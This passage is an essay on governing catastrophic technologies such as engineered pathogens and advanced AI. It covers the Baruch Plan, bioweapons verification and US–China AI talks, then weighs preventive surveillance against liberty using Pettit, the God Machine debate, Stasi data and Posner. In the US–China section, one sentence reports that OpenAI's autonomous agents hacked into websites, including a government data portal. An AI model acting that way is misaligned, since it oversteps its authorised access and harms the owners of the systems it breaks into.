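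A court hearing guards against officials who exaggerate a danger to gain power over a company. But the word "imminent" poorly describes the danger from published weights. Suppose a model gives novices a 5 per cent chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills a million people. No particular attack is imminent on the day of release, but after that day no one can keep the model out of their hands. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

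Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed intervening much earlier. In an outline of 30 November, reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he called for risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. He also proposed giving government the authority to block unsafe models, and possibly making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

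A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI, temporarily halt work on certain advanced models, and require government authorization to develop or distribute others, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill is the closest American counterpart to Barnett and Scher's Halt. It also calls for international agreements, since the threat of prison in the United States would do little to deter a laboratory in another country.

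## Why the authority would have to be global, and whether it could be built

A country can tolerate most dangers from foreign laboratories outside its jurisdiction, but it could not tolerate the risk of one releasing a pathogen that killed billions of people.

### The weakest link

Bostrom argues that with such a pathogen, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack a nearly perfect way of preventing attacks. That state might be otherwise well governed and refuse to monitor its people because its constitution protects their privacy. He still compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates, because it would impose a huge risk on everyone else.

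Suppose that each of 195 states has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through a year without a successful attack from its territory. If their failures are independent:

chance of at least one failure in a year = 1 − 0.999¹⁹⁵ ≈ 18%

Over ten years the chance rises to about 86 per cent. Every state would need to be about 99.995 per cent reliable to bring the yearly chance down to 1 per cent.

Assuming that states fail independently puts the yearly chance of at least one failure close to its maximum. That maximum is 19.5 per cent, which would apply if no two states ever failed in the same year. If many states bought the same software, with the same blind spot, they would tend to fail in the same years, and more years would pass without a failure. If all 195 always failed together, the yearly chance would be only 0.1 per cent. But a shared blind spot would probably make each state less reliable,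 since an attacker who discovered it could use it against any of them.

Differences in risk between states hardly change the total risk if the average stays the same, but they matter a great deal for policy. Suppose that 194 states are 99.99 per cent reliable and one, which refuses to monitor anybody, is 90 per cent reliable. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 12 per cent. That chance would fall to 2 per cent if the last state met the others' standard, so they would have a strong motive to force it to. Even a tiny country could matter, because plotters can travel and a country known to have no cameras would attract them. Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, would almost certainly have no plotters only if they were spread evenly around the world.

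The argument is much weaker for a bomb that destroys one city, because most of the harm would fall near the explosion. It also doesn't show that every state needs cameras, and Bostrom allows for any other method that works equally well. A world authority wouldn't make the monitoring itself more accurate either. Even if it brought every state up to 99.9 per cent, the yearly risk would still be 18 per cent.

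### Four ways to cover every country

A world state is only one of the possible arrangements. They differ in whom they could compel.

| Arrangement | What it could enforce | Against whom | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| World state | Its own laws, through its own police and courts | Individuals, companies and national officials | Nobody outside it could restrain it |
| One dominant power | Its demands, through sanctions or force | Weaker governments | It would not police itself |
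| Treaty body with inspectors | Reports and inspections | Governments that have joined | It needs powerful members to punish a violator |
| Parallel national systems | Each country's own laws | People within its borders | Nobody can compel a government that does little |

The first three could count as world authorities, though a treaty body would need force behind it. Bostrom notes that a single superpower would be enough in theory if it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He also suggests that a global institution could keep some nuclear weapons of its own, in case a state secretly built new ones.

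Governments already use the fourth arrangement against terrorists. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists and other private groups. Hughes wrote in 2007 that some countries faithfully brought their own rules into line with such agreements, but most did not. The United Nations had more than 100,000 people on peacekeeping missions at the time, but it could not force Sudan to admit investigators or troops to Darfur.

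Parallel systems have a deeper problem when the danger comes from governments. A national surveillance system might flag an unlicensed laboratory, but a government's own weapons laboratory would have a licence, and the officials who ordered the work would also control the cameras. The Soviet Union watched its citizens closely while running a huge biological weapons programme, and that surveillance helped to keep the programme secret. Close control of citizens also makes it easier to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda for a war. Bostrom sees one way surveillance might help, by making promises to disarm easier to verify. But foreign inspectors would need access to the recordings, and a government preparing for war would be the least likely to give it.

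### The plans of 1946

The most serious attempt to put a weapon under a world authority began within months of Hiroshima. In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to propose a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it in January. The US State Department needed a plan to present to the commission, so a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, asked five consultants to write one. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, chaired the group. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company.

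Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in less than eight weeks. They started with the obvious idea of banning the bomb and sending inspectors to check, but concluded unanimously that this would not work if each country kept its own nuclear industry. Most of the steps towards a power station are also steps towards a bomb, so a country could obey the rules for years and then switch.

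Inspection would also be a miserable job. The consultants cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant of the kind then in use would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, tracking where scientists, and probably students, were working. The best experts would not want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith, and those who did would fall behind the science and not know to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Every question would also imply that the host country was lying, which could frighten its neighbours into starting secret projects of their own.

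The consultants therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the dangerous parts of the industry. It would run the uranium mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material, and would do its own research. Countries could still operate power stations and laboratories under licence. This would make violations much easier to recognize, because any enrichment plant that didn't belong to the authority would be one. Inspectors wouldn't have to work out what the plant was for, as they do when countries may enrich uranium for fuel.

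The plan relied on uranium as a choke point, because it was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would have them all. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the plan was also to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but this was a technical mistake because such fuel is not possible.

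President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. He also added penalties, calling in his speech of 14 June for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). The offences would include possessing a bomb, separating material for one and running a dangerous plant without a licence, so a country could be punished before it had harmed anybody. Baruch warned that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

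Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its decisions, and Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a violator. This became the most famous point of dispute, but it probably mattered little in practice. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the only real sanction against a great power would have been war, which other countries could threaten under any voting rules.

The order of events mattered more. The United States would keep making bombs until the later stages, while the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources early on. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Under the plan, it would have to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

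Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Each would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have given up its arsenal before anyone could check whether other countries were building bombs. On 31 July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*, Gromyko added that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but said the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

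Papers from Stalin's files, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that some Soviet officials thought this position was weak. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but the proposal placed these bodies under the Security Council, where he would have a veto. In late December the UN commission voted ten to none for a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

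Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials also preferred to keep the bomb, partly because they expected their monopoly to last. But two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

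Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that, even with goodwill, inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed a great deal about Soviet defences. A list of secret factories, for example, could have been used to choose targets in a war. A world authority over AI or biology would face the same trade-off wherever an inspector could learn something that a rival's army or companies wanted to know.

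### Holdouts, delay and secrecy

Only two governments really mattered in 1946. A system against engineered plagues would need nearly every government to join and stay in. If each of 195 states had a 99 per cent chance of taking part at any given time, all of them would be taking part only 14 per cent of the time. Bostrom points out that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another that had agreed may have changed its mind. Negotiators also have to explain why an agreement is needed, answer objections and settle the details, which can take decades even when everybody accepts that the stakes are high.

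Secrecy makes this harder, because governments would face the same dilemma as Szilard in Bostrom's story. In August 1945, the United States published a semi-technical account of how it had built the bomb, partly to mark out what scientists could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police had the account translated and printed 30,000 copies.

The weakest-link argument is strongest for biological weapons, which governments have already agreed to ban. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, prohibits developing or possessing them. It has no inspectors and no routine system for checking whether members comply. A member can complain to the Security Council, but a permanent member could veto the investigation.

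In the 1990s, the treaty's members began negotiating an addition that would have let inspectors visit laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the talks collapsed. Hughes attributes the American decision to concern for trade secrets and the secrecy of biodefence research. Developing countries had also insisted on help in acquiring biotechnology for peaceful purposes. In 2022, half a century after the treaty opened for signature, its members set up a working group to consider verification again.

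Governments have accepted much more oversight of chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 with a permanent inspectorate, which by 2023 had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members declared, some 72,000 tonnes. So states will sometimes admit foreign inspectors to military sites. But thousands of tonnes of nerve agent are much easier to keep track of than a pathogen, which can be grown from a few frozen drops. The inspectors also found that Syria's declaration was incomplete, and Syria used chemical weapons after it joined.

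### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks these obstacles will delay a world state without preventing it. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), he defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. Countries could keep their cultures, governments and perhaps even their armies, but none could lawfully decide by itself to go to war. He guessed that a world state would take one or two centuries to form.

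Wendt relies on two pressures. The first is that competition between states makes weapons steadily more destructive, so states become less able to protect their people alone. That pressure by itself might lead only to an empire. The second, an idea he takes from Hegel, is that people and nations want others to recognize them as equals. Those who are denied this will keep resisting, so each arrangement breaks down until one gives everyone equal standing. He expects states to begin with bare competition, then accept common rules, stop treating war as a normal way to settle disputes, defend one another against aggressors and finally give up the right to make war on their own.

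Vaughn Shannon replied in the same journal in 2005 that this leaves too little room for choice, since leaders who see where the process is heading could decide to stop it. Wendt answered that choices affect how the process unfolds and how fast, but that the pressures behind it would return after every setback. This makes his prediction very hard to test, because any failure can count as a delay. Realists, who explain international politics by power and national interest, can also point to nuclear deterrence. More destructive weapons have so far made the great powers more careful about fighting one another and given them little reason to merge.

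Even if Wendt is right, the world state might come too late. At a 1 per cent yearly risk of devastation, civilization would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting one century and a 13 per cent chance of lasting two. His world state would also be designed to end wars between countries, so it would still have to decide whether to watch individuals.

### American and Chinese positions in late 2026

Neither of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, has offered to put its laboratories under an international authority. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI by international bodies. China speaks far more warmly of global governance, and in July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. China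 Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organization as outside the United Nations system and lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan among its founders. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) gives the organization's aims as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but mentions no power to inspect laboratories or punish members.

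Direct talks between the two countries have produced modest results. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The channel could matter in a crisis. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing would need a quick way to find out whether Washington had ordered it. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what will count as an incident and who will answer at each end.

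The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his statement and the Chinese account, in which Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Such a promise would be very hard to verify, because a country could remove the human from a weapon's controls with a software update.

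Three days before Xi and Trump met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The summit produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

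### Agreement among the few states that matter

A world authority may be unnecessary if only a few states can build the dangerous technology. If three states hold a capability and each is 99.9 per cent reliable in a given year, the yearly chance of a failure is 0.3 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for 195 states. Three governments can also reach an agreement more easily than 195. After smallpox was eradicated, for example, the World Health Organization did not need to monitor every laboratory indefinitely. Countries destroyed their remaining samples or sent them away, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, still have official permission to hold the live virus. The organization inspects both. Nobody can be sure that no other samples survive, but guarding two known laboratories is much easier than guarding hundreds.

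Nuclear arms control also worked mainly through the states with the most weapons. The world's arsenals have fallen from their Cold War peak to about 12,000 warheads, largely because Washington and Moscow made cuts, many under treaties they verified with satellites and on-site inspections. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so any agreement would have required very different sacrifices from each side. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal military power might have made a bargain easier then. Once both sides had arsenals that could survive an attack, each could accept limits without depending on the other's good faith. But these agreements can lapse, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

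At the launch of China's new organization, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He has a point about fairness, because every country would bear the risk and most would have no vote. But giving every country a vote would not by itself make anyone safer. If the United States and China agreed to limit the largest training runs and let each other check compliance, the limits would cover most of the developers now able to do such runs. The two countries could also press chip suppliers to refuse customers who would not accept the same limits.

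The approach depends on the capability staying scarce. It suits enriched uranium, and large AI training runs while they still need tens of thousands of chips. It would not be enough for a pathogen that any competent laboratory could make, because the few governments involved would then have to persuade or coerce everyone else. Where the approach applies, its great advantage is that it can start early. Two governments can exchange inspectors or agree to report accidents without waiting for the other 193, and if one breaks the agreement, the other will still have its own laboratories, police and armed forces.

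## What preventive surveillance costs in liberty

Even a surveillance system that worked perfectly and was always run by honest officials would reduce people's liberty. They would lose privacy, and many would become careful about what they said. They would also live under officials who could interfere in their lives at any moment. And since no real system works perfectly, officials would sometimes punish or restrain people who had done nothing wrong. Reducing one of these four harms may not reduce the others. Blurring faces in a video, for example, protects privacy but doesn't help someone who has been wrongly detained.

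### Privacy and self-censorship

People lose privacy when others learn what they wanted to keep to themselves, even if nobody uses the information. A patient tells a doctor things he would hide from his employer, and a couple may argue differently with a guest in the house. A freedom tag would record both conversations. In Bostrom's version, the software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them, but an officer could still watch the rest.

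Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge in Chicago, thought that monitoring did little harm if computers did most of it. In his 2006 book *Not a Suicide Pact*, he suggested that the American government could lawfully intercept all electronic communications, provided that software kept people from reading any that contained no clue to terrorism. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove describes the proposal in a critical review for TeachPrivacy. How well the software would protect privacy depends on how many false alarms it raises. At the daily rate in the earlier example, officers would look into the private affairs of nearly a third of the population within a year.

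People censor themselves when they believe they are being watched, so a dummy camera may silence them even though it records nothing. A secret wiretap takes away their privacy but doesn't change what they say. Bostrom worries that people who think everything is on record will become more guarded and conventional, for fear of an outrage mob or a permanent mark against them. Others would then never hear the unpopular opinion or the warning that a colleague was afraid to give. Bostrom also thinks surveillance might make people trust one another more by reducing crime.

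### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends an old republican idea of freedom, under which a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with him at will, a condition Pettit calls domination. Sparrow's *Better Living Through Chemistry?* explains it with Pettit's example of a slave whose master happens to be kind, and who could stop anything the slave tried to do but never does. Most people still think the slave is unfree, because everything he does depends on the master's continued goodwill.

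Someone could wear a freedom tag all his life and never hear from a freedom officer. His privacy might even be intact, if nobody had looked at his recordings. But if the officers could interfere whenever they liked, he would be in the same position as a slave whose master leaves him alone.

Any police force has some power of this kind, but Pettit argues that power does not dominate people who control it through elections, courts and a real chance to contest decisions. Domination is therefore an objection to unchecked surveillance more than to surveillance as such. But an official with recordings of people's whole lives could find something to use against almost anyone, so the checks would have to be much stronger than those on an ordinary police officer.

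### Punishment, prevention and the God Machine

*Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) distinguishes deterrence from what Rich calls impossibility structures, which are government measures that physically prevent a crime. A traffic-light camera deters drivers from running a red light by threatening a fine, but they can still choose to do it. A device that senses the light and applies the brakes removes that choice. Impossibility structures apply to everyone, without any court having found that a particular person is dangerous.

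With prevention of this kind, nobody gets hurt, and the would-be offender avoids prison and the harm it would do to his family and prospects. The brake also treats all drivers alike, whereas police officers may choose unfairly whom to stop. But the brake would also stop someone rushing an injured passenger to hospital. Americans have disliked even mild versions. In the 1970s, regulators required new cars that would not start until the driver had fastened the seat belt, and public outcry led Congress to forbid the requirement.

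The panopticon lies between the camera and the brake, because it stops attacks by sending people to talk to a suspect or arrest him.

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagine a computer that monitors every person's mental states. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, the God Machine changes their mind within nanoseconds, without their noticing. It ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft, because interfering with freedom is itself bad and is justified only when it prevents a greater harm. Nobody expects such a machine soon, if ever. Savulescu and Persson use it to ask what would be wrong with perfect prevention if it involved no mistakes, prisons or police brutality.

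Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, argue that very little is wrong with a machine that prevents horrific acts such as murder. They concede that it would interfere with people more than laws do, because people can break laws but could not disobey the machine. They think the horror of the acts justifies this. A murderer takes away every choice his victim would have made, so a world without murder might well contain more freedom in total.

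They also argue that the machine would take nothing from people who never plan an atrocity. Suppose someone considers the reasons and decides to do the right thing, but the machine would have stepped in if he had started to decide otherwise. Because it stayed idle, he acted for the same reasons he would have had without it, and he deserves the same praise. The argument comes from a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

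John Harris, a bioethicist at the University of Manchester, replies that people can lose a freedom without ever trying to use it. In Harris (2016), *Moral Blindness*, he imagines that officials have secretly cancelled someone's passport. The owner never travels and never finds out, but he is no longer free to leave the country, and Harris thinks the officials have wronged him. Harris also describes seriously ill people who keep a lethal dose of painkillers in case life becomes unbearable. If the machine replaced the pills with sugar, those who died naturally would never know, but they would have lost a choice that mattered to them.

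Both sides seem to be right, but about different questions. Frankfurt's argument shows that a person can be responsible for a choice even when he had no alternative, but not that the missing alternative was worthless. Harris's passport case is good evidence that some alternatives are worth having. But Harris's examples concern things people may reasonably want to do. The freedom to torture a child is much harder to value, and Persson and Savulescu make this point by citing Ivan Karamazov's protest, in Dostoevsky's novel, against a God who permits such cruelty. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* adds that Harris often seems inconsistent about why the freedom to do wrong matters, although two of his reasons, that autonomy requires it and that virtue depends on it, are compatible.

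Sparrow's objection from domination is harder to answer, because a machine that can remove the intention to murder could remove any other intention too. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review which acts the machine prevents, but they would permanently forbid some acts and permanently permit others. If members of the assembly began to decide otherwise, the machine would change their minds. Persson and Savulescu argue that voters can be badly wrong and mention Hitler's election in 1933, although his party won the most seats but never a majority in a free election, and the president appointed him chancellor. An assembly whose members cannot form the intention to overrule the machine does not control it, so by Pettit's standard the domination remains.

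The panopticon is less troubling in this respect. If the police stop someone on the way to an attack, they don't change how he thinks. He can still explain himself, appeal to a court and tell a journalist that the officers were wrong.

### Breaking laws and changing them

Perfect enforcement would also make it harder to discover that a law is bad. *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013), an essay on the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike's website, points out that Minnesota legalized same-sex marriage in 2013, although homosexual sex had in effect been illegal there until 2001. If the police had immediately caught and jailed everyone who broke the earlier law, few voters would have known any same-sex couples. The essay makes the same argument about Washington and Colorado, where people used marijuana before it was legal. Bruce Schneier agrees in *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions*.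 He thinks there has to be a period, often decades long, when something is still illegal but more and more people tolerate it and see that it does no harm.

Court challenges to a law also often depend on someone breaking it. Richard and Mildred Loving got Virginia's ban on interracial marriage overturned by appealing their convictions for breaking it. Rich gives similar examples from challenges to Texas laws against flag burning and gay sex. For people who burned their draft cards during the Vietnam War, breaking the law was part of the message. Stanford CIS (2010), from a research centre on internet law, cites the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's worry that civil disobedience becomes impossible once technology prevents the act. Rosa Parks could defy segregation on a bus in Alabama only because she was physically able to stay in her seat. Rich adds that prevention can make a law less visible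 to the public, because there is no trial for anyone to attend or write about.

None of these people wanted to legalize mass murder. A system that prevented only the release of plagues and the bombing of cities would still let people burn draft cards and enter forbidden marriages, and it would block no reform that anyone is likely to regret losing. This is a good defense of the God Machine, which acts only to prevent atrocities.

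It works less well for the panopticon, whose cameras would record minor offences as well as major ones. Bostrom's claim that the system might pay for itself also relies on using it against ordinary crime. A government could promise to ignore everything except weapons of mass destruction, but it would then lose most of the savings on police, courts and prisons. Uniform rules under a world authority would reduce liberty further, because people in one country could no longer look at another where something is legal and see how it turned out.

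### Acting before a crime

States already restrain some people without convicting them of a crime. Judges hold defendants before trial, doctors detain patients who may hurt somebody, and health officials quarantine infected travellers. In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the Oxford legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner ask what could justify such measures. They accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm, but object that preventive restrictions often lack the safeguards that surround punishment. A shoplifter facing a month in prison gets a trial and proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a terrorism suspect may get far less before years of curfew, because the law does not class the curfew as a punishment.

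Ashworth and Zedner start from a presumption of harmlessness. Officials should assume that each person has no intention of hurting anyone, much as courts assume that a defendant is innocent. A person can lose this protection, chiefly by committing a serious violent offence, but even then detention should be a last resort. The state should have to prove that he poses a significant risk of serious harm as an individual, not just as a member of some group. He should be able to challenge that judgment when officials make it and at regular intervals afterwards, and the state should not hold him in punitive conditions.

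They also allow the required level of risk to vary with the seriousness of the harm, which is sensible for ordinary violence but dangerous for catastrophes. Suppose a court would detain someone with a 50 per cent chance of killing one person, which is an expected toll of half a death. A one in two million chance of killing a million people has the same expected toll. Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if they could. If weapons of mass destruction became easy to make, a court that considered only expected deaths could therefore detain anyone, without any evidence about that person.

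Requiring evidence about the individual prevents this. It also rules out jailing people because unreliable indicators suggest a 1 per cent chance that they will attack a city (Bostrom's example), unless the indicators concern something they did. Surveillance could help provide evidence about the individual. A video of a man assembling a bomb is much fairer grounds for arresting him than his religion or the people he associates with.

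The proof required should also depend on what officials want to do. Asking someone to hold a flask up to the camera takes him a minute, so a one-in-a-thousand suspicion might be enough. Holding him for an hour while an inspector looks at the flask requires more, and holding him for a year should require a trial. Preparing an act of terrorism has been a crime in Britain since 2006, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and prosecutors must prove the intention beyond reasonable doubt. Such a law lets police act early while a court still decides guilt. If nine out of ten suspects remaining after the staged checks described earlier were guilty, the checks would justify a quick arrest, but one suspect in ten would still be innocent.

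### East Germany's informers

The best measurement of how heavy surveillance affects a society comes from East Germany. In the 1980s its secret police, the Stasi, listed about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 informers, together more than 1.3 per cent of the population. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. People suspected of disloyalty could lose a university place or a promotion, and their relatives often got into trouble too.

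Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, tried to find out how much of this damage lasted after the country's end in 1990. Because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state, the researchers compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. Each Stasi district office chose its own methods, while the government ran nearly everything else centrally. These neighbouring counties therefore had the same laws and economic plan but could have quite different numbers of informers. To reduce the influence of a county's own characteristics, the researchers predicted its number of informers from the average in the other counties of its district. They then used a household survey to follow people who had lived in these counties before the Berlin Wall fell.

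Informers who actively spied made up 0.38 per cent of the population in the average county, and between 0.12 and 1.03 per cent across all of them. An increase of one standard deviation, or 0.14 percentage points, had these effects:

| Outcome after 1990 | Effect of one standard deviation more informers |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 of a standard deviation lower |
| Cooperative behaviour towards others | 0.18 of a standard deviation lower |
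| Monthly income | €84 lower |
| Share of time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |

The effect on trust is modest, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. But the survey measured trust in 2003 and 2008, more than a decade after the Stasi had gone. People from heavily watched counties also took less interest in politics and were less likely to become self-employed. The lost income was about €1,000 a year, several times the $140 that Bostrom suggests a tag might cost. Lichter and colleagues (2021) reported the same lasting loss of trust in the journal version of the study.

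Every East German county had informers, so the comparison is between counties with more and counties with fewer, and it cannot show the total harm of being watched. It also includes the effects of the Stasi's other actions, such as arresting people and ruining careers. People who know that a camera is recording them have no reason to suspect their friends, so universal cameras might damage trust between neighbours less than informers did. They would probably damage trust in the state just as much if the state used them as the Stasi used its files.

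### Readers after the leaks of 2013

Surveillance can also change behaviour in a democracy that punishes nobody for reading. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, tested this in 2016 with Wikipedia's public counts of page views. He chose 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, using a list of keywords the US Department of Homeland Security had drawn up for monitoring social media. He then compared the trend in views before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's first leak made NSA surveillance front-page news.

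Views had been rising until June 2013, when they suddenly fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure. They continued to decline afterwards. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so most of the lost readers were presumably students, journalists or curious people who did not want to look suspicious.

The counts don't show who stopped reading or why, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. The NSA had also been collecting data for years before the leaks, so the readers were reacting to publicity rather than to closer surveillance. That makes the result more relevant to the panopticon, since people wearing a camera around the neck would always know they could be watched. But they might also get used to it, as people have to cameras in shops.

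In an experiment that Schneier discusses, Elizabeth Stoycheff showed participants a made-up Facebook post about American air strikes and reminded some of them that the government monitors the internet. Those who thought surveillance was justified became less willing to comment when they believed most people disagreed with them. If that pattern holds more widely, even a popular surveillance system could narrow public debate. Penney's 2025 book, *Chilling Effects*, similarly argues that surveillance not only makes people afraid of breaking the law but also makes them conform to what they think others expect.

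All of this research measures the effects of small changes in the amount of surveillance or in people's awareness of it, and none of it covers cameras in every home. It is better evidence that surveillance reduces liberty than of how large the reduction would be.

### Posner's balance

Posner describes constitutional rights as one pan of a scale, with public safety in the other. When danger grows, judges should give safety more weight, and when it passes they should give more to liberty. In an earlier book, *Catastrophe* (2004), he applied a similar calculation to biological terrorism. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of that book, sets out the numbers. The worst attack might kill 100 million Americans. At $7 million a life the loss is $700 trillion, which Posner rounds up to $1,000 trillion to include other harm. The government was spending about $2 billion a year on prevention,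 so:

implied yearly probability = spending ÷ loss = $2 billion ÷ $1,000 trillion = 2 in a million

Anyone who thinks an attack is more likely than that should want the government to do more. Parson guesses the yearly chance is between one in 10,000 and one in 100, and agrees that the government should do more.

But the method doesn't show what the government should do, as Parson points out, and many of the options restrict liberty instead of costing money. Suppose that a surveillance programme would reduce the risk by 1 per cent. If the yearly chance of an attack is one in 10,000, the reduction is worth $1 billion a year, or about $3 for each American. If the chance is one in 100, it is worth about $300 each. Many people who would refuse to give up some privacy for $3 would do so for $300, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

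Posner admits that the weights are subjective and reflect each judge's temperament. In *Judge Richard Posner on Civil Liberties*, Harcourt (2007) argues that the result depends mostly on an earlier choice between judging a whole programme and judging each search within it. In 1998 the police in Indianapolis stopped 1,161 vehicles at roadblocks and made 55 arrests for drugs. Judged as a programme, the roadblocks looked good, because many stops led to arrests and each driver lost only a few minutes. Posner still ruled against them, because the police had no reason to suspect any particular driver. He warned that judging whole programmes might justify the kind of policing found in totalitarian countries, such as random drug tests for pedestrians.

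He made an exception for emergencies. If police had a credible tip that an unidentified terrorist was driving a car full of dynamite into the city, they could stop everybody. Harcourt objects that the exception then covers nearly everything, since almost any measure looks worthwhile compared with a terrorist attack. The argument for universal surveillance has the same structure. Such surveillance can be justified only as a programme, because it watches billions of people whom nobody has any reason to suspect. The dynamite example is persuasive largely because it involves a particular car and would be over in a day.

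Solove accepts that judges should weigh the harms of surveillance against its benefits, but thinks Posner does this badly. Posner largely assumes that the threat is grave and says little about what surveillance does to people. He also relies on leaks to expose abuses while wanting to punish newspapers that publish them. Solove's most useful point is that the choice is usually between surveillance with a judge's oversight and surveillance without it. If getting a warrant makes a programme 5 per cent less effective, liberty has to outweigh only that 5 per cent, not the programme's whole value. Getting a warrant would hardly hinder an investigation of a laboratory project that takes months. But if police had only 15 minutes to stop a bomb, waiting for a judge could let it destroy the city, and any review would have to come afterwards.

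### Liberty after an attack

Defenders of surveillance can also argue that it protects liberty, since a catastrophic attack would end the liberty of the people it killed and survivors may lose much of theirs. Parson expects that such an attack would lead to restrictions far more severe than any under discussion when he wrote, and thinks civil libertarians should want to prevent one for that reason alone. He is equally critical of security advocates, who he thinks have not shown they can be trusted to keep restrictions to a minimum.

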